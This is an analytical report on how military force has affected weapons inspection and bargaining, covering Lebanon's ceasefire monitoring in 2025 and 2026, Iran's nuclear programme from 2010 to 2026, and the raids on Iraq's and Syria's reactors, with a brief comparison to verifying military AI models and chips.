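The Lebanese army responded on 6 June by warning that it could suspend cooperation with the monitoring committee on site inspections because of Israel's conduct. It had not made this threat before during the ceasefire, according to L'Orient Today's *Army threatens to 'suspend' coordination with monitoring committee* (2025).

Two days later soldiers were digging in Mrayjeh, at the site the army had already reported clear. *Under ceasefire committee pressure, LAF inspects alleged Hezbollah site in Mrayjeh-Laylaki* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2025) cites Lebanese media reports that the committee had told the army to dig ten metres down or Israel would bomb the site. The army first objected that it had to act on the committee's requests only south of the Litani. The ceasefire text gives this objection limited support, since it describes the work as "starting with" the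 south, which implies a later move north, but sets no date for that move.

The soldiers brought bulldozers, and three Israeli drones circled overhead. An unnamed military source said the soldiers found nothing. This is Beirut (2025) reported that they dug nine metres down, one metre more than the committee had requested. The Long War Journal reviewed residents' footage and could see only one hole that might have been ten metres deep. Residents told L'Orient Today, in *‘No military equipment detected’ during Lebanese Army inspection in Beirut's southern suburbs*, that this was the fourth inspection of the site since the ceasefire. On 10 June the army searched another ruined building at the committee's request, according to LBCI's *Lebanese Army inspects previously destroyed building in Beirut's suburbs* (2025).

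### Whether force helped or hurt inspection

The dig in Mrayjeh is some evidence that force made inspection more effective. The army dropped its objection to working north of the Litani, and the raid three days earlier had made the threat credible. Lebanese press reports citing unnamed diplomats describe a stronger example from April. Hezbollah reportedly kept soldiers out of a warehouse in the southern suburbs until Israel bombed it. The soldiers then went in and dismantled a missile, according to the same reports. The UN report confirms the strike and Israel's claim about missiles, but not the rest.

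A more intrusive search is not always much more informative. Suppose digging one deep hole had a one-in-four chance of finding a workshop that was there. Finding nothing would then lower a 50 per cent suspicion only to 43 per cent. Israel also has to trust the people digging. Katz told Lebanon to enforce the ceasefire properly and "not through coordinated displays", which suggests he thought some searches were staged. If so, a Lebanese army report that it had found nothing would do little to reassure him, however deep the army dug.

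The raid may also have reduced Lebanon's reason to cooperate. Searching a site harms the government because it risks a clash with Hezbollah and looks like obedience to Israel. If a strike would do the government five times as much harm as a search, searching is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a strike by more than 20 percentage points. A threat to bomb unsearched sites gives the government more reason to search, but bombing sites that the army has just offered to search weakens that reason, since the offer did not prevent the strike.

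The evidence from June is mixed. Israel spared the site that soldiers had searched, but within three days it was threatening that site too. The army's statement suggests that the raid had made it less willing to cooperate, but its conduct over the following days does not. The army may have had other reasons to keep cooperating. The United States and France had promised to help strengthen it, and unnamed Lebanese sources in *U.S. Criticizes Israeli Strikes in Lebanon, But Sticks to Disarmament-for-Withdrawal Plan* said Lebanon wanted the committee to stay. The sources also said, without specifying which strikes, that Washington had privately accepted that some buildings Israel bombed were not Hezbollah's.

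The government's later decisions are just as hard to attribute to the raid. In August 2025 the cabinet told the army to plan how to bring all weapons under state control by the end of the year, and in September it welcomed the army's plan. But Aoun had said in May that the state had already decided to do this, and on the day of the raid Prime Minister Nawaf Salam said the army had dismantled more than 500 military sites and arms depots south of the Litani.

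### After the war of 2026

Hezbollah joined the Iran war on 2 March 2026 by firing drones and missiles at northern Israel. It therefore still had drones after the 2025 raids, though, like Iran's, they may have come from storage. Israel pushed deeper into Lebanon, and by the end of June it occupied about a fifth of the country and Lebanese authorities had counted more than 4,250 dead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the fraught Israel-Lebanon accord that critics say was built to fail* (2026).

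The evacuation warnings also grew. After an Israeli order on 1 June, an estimated 200,000 people left Beirut's southern suburbs, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. The order signalled far less restraint than a map of eight buildings because it emptied much of a district.

Katz's condition, by contrast, became clearer. In L'Orient Today's *Israel says 'no calm in Beirut' unless Hezbollah stops attacks* (2026), he tied calm in Beirut to calm in northern Israel. Rocket fire is easier to detect than a hidden workshop, which may take weeks to find. An Israeli source told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that under the ceasefire announced in early June, a Hezbollah attack on Israeli civilian territory would entitle Israel to strike Dahiyeh. Israel struck Dahiyeh on 7 June after a missile attack, according to Axios' *Israel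 strikes Beirut after Hezbollah attack, risking Iran response* (2026). American officials denied having approved the strike.

The formal terms became more favourable to Israel. The 2024 text had preserved both states' right of self-defence. The April 2026 truce, whose text the Arabic outlet Elbalad published, let Israel act "at any time" against planned, imminent or ongoing attacks. It also made any extension depend partly on Lebanon showing that it could assert its sovereignty. An Israeli official told The Jerusalem Post that the burden of proof lay with Lebanon and Hezbollah (*US intends to lead Hezbollah disarmament, senior Israeli official tells 'Post'*, 2026).

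A framework agreement followed on 26 June. According to Martinez and Psaledakis (2026), in *Israel-Lebanon framework agreement sets process to disarm Hezbollah, Rubio says*, it allows Israel to return to its borders once the threat to its citizens is gone, and creates a Military Coordination Group of Israel, Lebanon and the United States. It sets no timetable for withdrawal. Hezbollah, which took no part in the talks, rejected it. The agreement creates a commitment problem, because Hezbollah would have to disarm first and then rely on Israel to leave.

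The two governments have tried to reduce that risk by working one area at a time. In July the Lebanese army moved into the southern town of Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh after Israeli troops left, according to Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). In August the two governments agreed on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as possible contributors to a foreign mission to verify Hezbollah's disarmament, as Cornwell and Gebeily (2026) reported in *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say*. Israel might trust foreign inspectors more than it trusted the Lebanese army. But the inspectors would need safe access to Hezbollah's sites, and Lebanon would need some assurance that Israel would wait for their findings before striking.

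Israel and Lebanon had still not resolved the dispute in October, when they held three days of military talks at US Central Command in Florida. Ben Ari (2026) wrote in *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament* that Israel was accusing Lebanon of failing to dismantle Hezbollah's infrastructure, and the UN peacekeepers who had hosted the original committee were preparing to leave.

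## Iran's nuclear programme, 2010 to 2026: bargaining after each attack

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has lasted more than twenty years. Since 2010, other states have attacked the programme several times, with inspections and negotiations in between. This history is the fullest record of how an attack on a weapons-related programme affects later bargaining.

The main issue is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it, most power reactors use 3 to 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons need about 90 per cent. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines linked in series. It denies wanting a bomb. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked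 body whose inspectors check what it declares.

| Round | What each side wanted before | What force destroyed | What inspectors could see afterwards | What each side offered next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | UN Security Council: a halt to enrichment. Iran: recognition of its right to enrich | About 1,000 centrifuges | The declared plants, on regular visits | Six powers: reactor fuel in exchange for uranium. Iran: talks on limits only after sanctions ended |
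| 2015 agreement and US withdrawal in 2018 | Six powers: limits and inspections. Iran: an end to sanctions | Nothing | Nearly all of the declared programme, until 2021 | US after withdrawing: relief only if enrichment ended. Iran: a return to the limits if it got the promised trade |
| Sabotage at Natanz, 2020 and 2021 | US: no enrichment, then from 2021 a return to the 2015 limits. Iran: sanctions lifted first | An assembly hall, a power system and many centrifuges | Declared uranium, but not the centrifuge workshops | Both: a return to the 2015 agreement, on terms they never settled |
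| Strikes of June 2025 | US: no enrichment in Iran. Iran: enrichment and sanctions relief | Three enrichment plants, wholly or largely, and other sites | Some undamaged sites | Europeans: a delay in UN sanctions in return for access. Iran: to export or dilute its most enriched uranium |
| War from February 2026 | US: no enrichment, and limits on missiles and armed groups. Iran: as before | Entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant, among others | One power station | Both in June: dilution inside Iran, with sanctions to be negotiated. Iran in November: to reopen the Strait of Hormuz if the blockade and sanctions ended |

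### From Stuxnet to 60 per cent

The Stuxnet worm took over the controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel made the worm together, though neither has admitted it. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, and IAEA inspectors could count the missing machines on their regular visits.

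Stuxnet met almost none of the conditions for coercion. The Security Council had been demanding a halt to enrichment since 2006, but nobody told Iran that its centrifuges would stop breaking if it complied, and for months the operators did not know they were under attack. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and increased its production of enriched uranium during 2010. Talks in Geneva and Istanbul that winter failed.

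The 2015 agreement followed years of sanctions and negotiation. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and run about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also let inspectors use cameras and electronic seals and gave them access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return, it got relief from nuclear sanctions. No attack accompanied the deal, but Israel had threatened one, and assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, so it is hard to say that force played no part.

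In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. His administration then demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, restrict its missiles and abandon its armed allies. Iran, the target of the coercion, faced a commitment problem because it had given up most of its uranium before the United States took back the reward. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps.

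In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran then announced that it would build a new assembly hall inside the mountains nearby. That site, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, is now too deep for most bombs to reach. In April 2021, a few days after talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna, another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged many of the centrifuges inside. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

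Inspectors lost much of their access in the same period. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and fewer inspections unless sanctions ended. In February 2021 Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond the sites a state has declared. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. Before the bombing of 2025, the IAEA (2025) had already concluded that it had lost track of Iran's centrifuges and would never be able to restore that knowledge.

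### The deadline of June 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader proposing new talks and reportedly gave him two months to reach a deal. American and Iranian envoys then held five rounds of indirect talks through Omani mediators. According to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*, the talks failed mainly because the United States insisted that Iran give up enrichment on its own soil.

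Iran had offered less than that. In May Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, told NBC News that Iran would get rid of its highly enriched uranium, enrich only to civilian levels and let inspectors check, if the United States lifted sanctions at once. His offer is a baseline for judging what force later achieved.

Israel attacked on 13 June. Trump said this was day 61 of a 60-day ultimatum, apparently counting from the first round of talks. But negotiators had scheduled a sixth round for 15 June, so Iran may reasonably have thought it still had time. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, and American bombers struck three days later. The surprise probably helped the bombers, but it also gave Iran a reason to distrust the next American timetable.

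The IAEA's role in these weeks still affects its relations with Iran. On 12 June its 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades. The finding concerned nuclear material and work that Iran had never declared or properly explained. The Arms Control Association, an American research group that favours negotiation, stressed in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* that the underlying report contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme. Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes how Iran then accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias.

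That June Iran had also told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is.

### Conflicting estimates of the damage

Israel struck nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. Estimates of the result varied widely:

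| Who gave the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Within hours | The key sites were "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment made with low confidence | 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Severe damage; several facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years, which could last if Iran did not get access to nuclear material |
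| Rafael Grossi of the IAEA | Late June | Severe but not total damage; some centrifuges could be enriching again within months |
| US Defense Department | 2 July | A delay of about two years |

Several of these people had a stake in the answer, and none of them had an inspector on the ground. Their estimates also measured different things. Grossi was talking about a few chains of centrifuges, which a country can set up in an ordinary industrial building, and Ratcliffe about whole facilities, so they could both be right. The Israeli estimate was openly conditional, and nobody could check whether its condition was met.

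Later evidence favours the higher estimates, at least for the sites that outsiders know about. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council in late October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025. So the known plants have been out of action for at least sixteen months. This evidence comes largely from satellite images, which would show construction at Natanz but would not reveal a few hundred centrifuges in an unmonitored warehouse.

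The attacks also missed most of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists 22 of them. The agency considers that the 2025 attacks affected seven that held nuclear material and one reactor still under construction, and it confirms that they missed 13. The remaining facility is the new plant at Isfahan, which Iran says was attacked.

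### Uranium that nobody has seen

The IAEA estimates that on the day Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Reaching 60 per cent takes nearly all of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so this stock matters more than the roughly nine tonnes of less enriched uranium Iran also held.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the IAEA as the strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and machinery. It promised to explain these measures later but has not done so. Inspectors know that before the war Iran kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in February 2026 and again in November. The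 Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency is worried about Iran moving uranium towards the new enrichment plant. The traffic could equally be crews burying the entrances more deeply, and satellite images cannot show which explanation is right.

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium. When inspectors visit a store of uranium, they weigh the containers, take samples and attach numbered seals, and they may leave a camera running. If the seals and the recording are intact on the next visit, inspectors know that nobody has opened the containers and don't have to measure everything again. The agency aims to detect the loss of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it told Iran on 30 July 2025 that a check was already overdue. By November 2026 it had gone about seventeen months without a check.

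Readmitting inspectors would not by itself restore a complete record of Iran's highly enriched uranium. They could weigh whatever Iran showed them, but they would also have to establish that it was the whole stock. The IAEA has a good starting figure, because it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. Suppose that Iran now presented 397 kilograms and said that the remaining 44 lay under collapsed rock at Isfahan. Inspectors would have accounted for 90 per cent of the stock, and the missing tenth would be roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's explanation might be true, but bombing bursts containers and buries rooms, which makes an honest shortfall look the same as a theft.

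Centrifuges are even harder to account for than uranium. With uranium, inspectors can work backwards from what remains, because what went into a plant should equal the product plus the waste, and they can compare both with the operators' records. They have no similar way to work out how many centrifuges workshops might have built since February 2021, so even if they counted every machine in every declared building, they would not know how many there should be.

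### Eighteen months of refusals

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law halted all cooperation beyond the basic NPT safeguards until Iran was assured that its sites would be safe, according to *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, a report by the Iranian news agency IMNA. Parliament was in effect asking for an assurance that the ultimatum had not offered.

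Inspections partly resumed that autumn. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, bombed or not. Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian broadcaster, reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites. But Britain, France and Germany had offered to delay the return of UN sanctions only if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and talked to the United States. They judged that Iran had not done so, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling for detailed reporting on the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

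After the second war began on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped its work in Iran again. Since then its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June, September and October. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Both sides restated their positions in November. On the 15th, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. He added that the IAEA probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. At a meeting four days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said at the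 meeting that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Gharibabadi's suspicion has some basis. In the worked example of a limited strike, inspectors who confirmed that a programme had survived made a second strike worthwhile, and Iran has already been through a second round. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, the day before Grossi addressed the board. But the suspicion explains only some of Iran's refusals. The IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, lists repeated requests to inspect the Tehran Research Reactor and a set of laboratories in the capital. The 2025 attacks hit neither,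 so inspectors could have learned little there about American bombs. Iran may fear that inspectors would help an attacker choose new targets, or it may be withholding access because it has little else left to trade.

Grossi now asks for less than immediate full inspections. He has suggested reviving parts of the Cairo agreement and has urged "incremental steps" that take account of Iran's security concerns. Iran would lose little militarily if inspections started with the undamaged laboratories, but the agency would not learn much there about the missing uranium.

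### What each side offered in 2026

The first talks since the 2025 strikes took place in Oman on 6 February 2026, while American forces gathered in the region. Ebrahim and Salem (2026), in *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*, note that Trump had threatened to attack if Iran refused a nuclear deal or used lethal force against protesters. Washington wanted limits on Iran's missiles and allied armed groups as well as an end to enrichment. Iran could have met one of these demands and still expected an attack over the others.

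Iran was reportedly considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, in return for sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich. It is unclear how firm this was. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that on 26 February, just before a session in Geneva ended, Iranian state television said Tehran rejected any transfer abroad. Oman's foreign minister nevertheless saw "significant progress" and announced technical talks in Vienna for the following week. The war began on 28 February, the second time in nine months that an attack had come between rounds of talks.

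The new strikes seem to have changed little in the nuclear programme. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. The uranium remained unaccounted for. Repeat strikes achieve less once the surface plants are in ruins and whatever survived is underground.

On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed the Islamabad Memorandum, which declared the war over and set sixty days for negotiating a final agreement. In the text published by the Iran Chamber Society, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), each side undertook not to start a military operation against the other or threaten one, which was a better assurance than any before the war. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The two governments would agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium, and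 Iran would at least dilute it at home under IAEA supervision ("down-blending on site"). They left enrichment itself for later. The text envisaged an end to all sanctions, but at first the United States would only waive them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

These terms suggest that Washington had moved further than Tehran. In February Trump wanted no enrichment at all. *Iran may continue low-level uranium enrichment, Trump says* (Poladova, 2026), a second-hand account of his interview with *The New York Times*, reports that in June he said he could accept a 15-year restriction and low-level enrichment that the military could never use. Iran had already offered to give up its most enriched uranium in May 2025, before either war, so the bombing explains little of why it made the same offer again. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably explains more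 of the American shift than anything that happened at the nuclear sites.

The assurance failed almost immediately. The two sides were exchanging strikes by 28 June, and on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. Eleven days later Iran said that the United States had stopped honouring all of its commitments and that it was responding in kind. The IAEA never supervised any dilution.

By the autumn neither government seemed in a hurry. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran's top security official proposing direct talks on the war and the nuclear programme, and Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic work. At the end of the month Iran proposed reopening the strait within 48 hours once the United States had lifted its blockade and removed sanctions. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* mentions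 no nuclear terms in the proposal, but according to Lebanon24, Araghchi said that some of the mediators' ideas for the uranium enriched to 60 per cent deserved study.

Trump told reporters that if the United States did anything more, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain. Sky News Arabia quotes him as adding that his government had seen no real activity there. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies satellite images, describes the mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge work. Trump's threat is unusually specific about the target but much less specific about what Iran would have to do to avoid an attack, especially if Iran is already doing nothing there. On 3 November, Iran had written to the IAEA citing Trump's threats against its nuclear sites as a reason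 for refusing normal inspections.

### Time gained and warning lost

Defenders of the strikes can point to a delay. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from 408.6 kilograms in mid-May 2025 to 440.9 on 13 June. At that pace it would have passed a tonne by October 2026. As far as anyone can tell, the known plants have produced nothing since the strikes. Iran might have stopped under a negotiated deal, but it had been enriching to 60 per cent for four years without one.

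A tonne of enriched uranium would have been worse than 440 kilograms, though perhaps not twice as bad, since a country's first few weapons change its bargaining position far more than its twentieth. The more serious objection is that bombing can reduce the warning other governments get, even when it delays the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs a month to turn its stock into weapon-grade uranium at plants that inspectors visit every week. Other governments would have about three weeks to react. If bombing forces the state to start again at a small hidden plant, the job might take a year. But if intelligence agencies find the plant only a fortnight before the work is finished, other governments have two weeks to react instead of three.

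American and Israeli intelligence may well do better than that. Both countries have repeatedly found people and places that Iran's government wanted to hide. But they could do so in 2024 too, when they also had inspectors' figures to compare with their own.

Force was not the only cause of the lost visibility. The biggest early cuts in access, in 2021, followed an assassination and sabotage, but also the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and the sanctions that came with it. Iran has also retaliated against IAEA board resolutions. After one in November 2024, it announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it ended the Cairo agreement over another a year later. Iran treats access as something to withhold whenever it is displeased, so it might have withheld it even without the attacks.

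Under sanctions and censure, Iran restricted inspections, but inspectors kept measuring its declared uranium until 12 June 2025. Since the bombing, they have measured none of the stock that matters. The strikes seem to have delayed Iran's work at the known plants by at least sixteen months, but neither Israel nor the United States has yet used that time to reach an agreement. Whether the delay outweighs the loss of measurements depends largely on whether Iran has a working set of centrifuges somewhere nobody has looked, which the attacks made much harder to find out.

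### Uranium and software

Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was its nuclear programme's most valuable product and also the part that survived best. It could be moved by lorry, unlike the enormous plants. An attacker would face the same problem in a more extreme form with a military AI programme, because a trained model can be copied to another site while the original stays in the computing centre.

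This matters even more for inspection. If inspectors find and seal all 440.9 kilograms of uranium, they know that none of it is anywhere else. Finding a model's weights on a server shows only that one copy is there, and sealing the server does nothing about any other copies. Inspectors can also compare what enters an enrichment plant with what comes out, but they have no equivalent check for weights, because copying a file uses up nothing that they could later find missing.

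AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because inspectors can count them and a state needs a great many. But Iran's centrifuges show that once production has gone unmonitored for several years, inspectors have no total to check the machines against. A record of AI chips would probably have to start at the factory and continue without long gaps, and a war is likely to cause such a gap.

The difference also affects what a state can offer in a settlement. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had diluted its enriched uranium by watching the process and weighing the material, and Iran would need time and working centrifuges to enrich it again. A government that deleted a military AI model in front of inspectors would prove only that it no longer had that copy.

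## Iraq and Syria, 1981 to 2018: strikes, inspections and disarmament under threat

The effects of strikes and inspections are somewhat easier to tell apart in Iraq and Syria than in Iran, which has been through sabotage, bombing, inspections and talks, sometimes within a single year. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, each in a single surprise raid. Both countries later gave up weapons to international inspectors under threat of force from other states, Iraq after 1991 and Syria after 2013.

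### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, which became known as Osirak. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. But Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

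Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor was brute force, because Israel had complained about Iraq's nuclear work for years but gave Iraq no ultimatum and no way to save the reactor. Israel did not warn the United States, its main ally, either. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, telephoned the American ambassador with the news, which caught the Reagan administration off guard, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*.

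Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981). It condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA safeguards, which the agency said Iraq had so far respected. The Council also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid*, Reagan had already approved a strategy on 12 June of condemning Israel harshly without punishing it.

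Iraq then wasted much of the sympathy it had gained. Saddam appealed for international help in getting the Arabs nuclear weapons to deter Israel, which made Iraq's Western suppliers more aware of the risk of helping it, according to the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983).

### Whether the raid delayed Iraq

Nobody knows how quickly Osirak could have produced a bomb's worth of plutonium. The most sophisticated designs need about 5 kilograms, and estimates of the reactor's yearly output differed by a factor of 25:

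| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with uranium in the core's spare positions | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These figures all assume that Iraq could have made the plutonium without anyone stopping it. Reiter thinks this very unlikely. French technicians were at the reactor every day, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect it until 1989. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries. The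 CIA agreed that Iraq would find it very hard to hide a uranium blanket from the French or the IAEA.

Critics of the inspections, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, had some grounds for doubt. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980, and wartime blackouts could have interrupted camera surveillance. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during that gap and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His answer is more reassuring about those few months than about what Iraq might have tried over a decade.

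Iraq's response to the raid is better documented. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, because leaving would have revealed his intentions. IAEA inspectors could then go on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

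The deception worked for some time. In August 1981 the State Department warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Yet in June 1983, nearly two years after Jafar's return, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, though it noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy.

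Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later reactor outside safeguards, not to make plutonium for a weapon.

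Reiter is less sure than Braut-Hegghammer that the weapons programme began only after the raid. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. This is weak evidence of an earlier start, because his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom former colleagues and a UN weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his role. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that Saddam's commitment increased sharply after June 1981.

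Tamsett's best argument is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He credits Israel's 1981 raid, because it pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which gave its engineers persistent trouble. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War that followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait stopped him, and Israel could not have foreseen that in 1981.

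Any estimate of how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If the secret programme would have had enough material for its first bomb in 1994, and an undamaged Osirak would have supplied that much by 1989, the raid delayed the bomb by five years. But if inspectors would have prevented Iraq from using Osirak for weapons, and Saddam would have waited until 1985 to start enriching in secret, the same 13-year pace would have given Iraq the material in 1998. In that case, the raid brought the bomb four years closer. The evidence about inspections makes the second scenario more plausible, but it can't rule out the first.

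### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. North Korea was helping to build the reactor, which had not yet started up. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, President Bush thought the mission would be simple for the air force but decided that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would bring severe "blowback". Israel gave Syria no public warning and did not acknowledge the raid until 2018.

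Israel's silence signalled very little about what it would do next, but it probably helped to keep the raid limited. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so by its own account it had lost nothing important enough to avenge. Hardly any foreign leaders condemned Israel, whereas the UN Security Council had voted unanimously to condemn its 1981 strike on Iraq.

Israel's raid made the site harder to inspect. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and IAEA inspectors did not reach it until June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria had broken its obligations by not declaring it. If Israel had taken its intelligence to the IAEA before attacking, inspectors could have asked to see an intact building, though Syria might have refused or stalled until the reactor was running.

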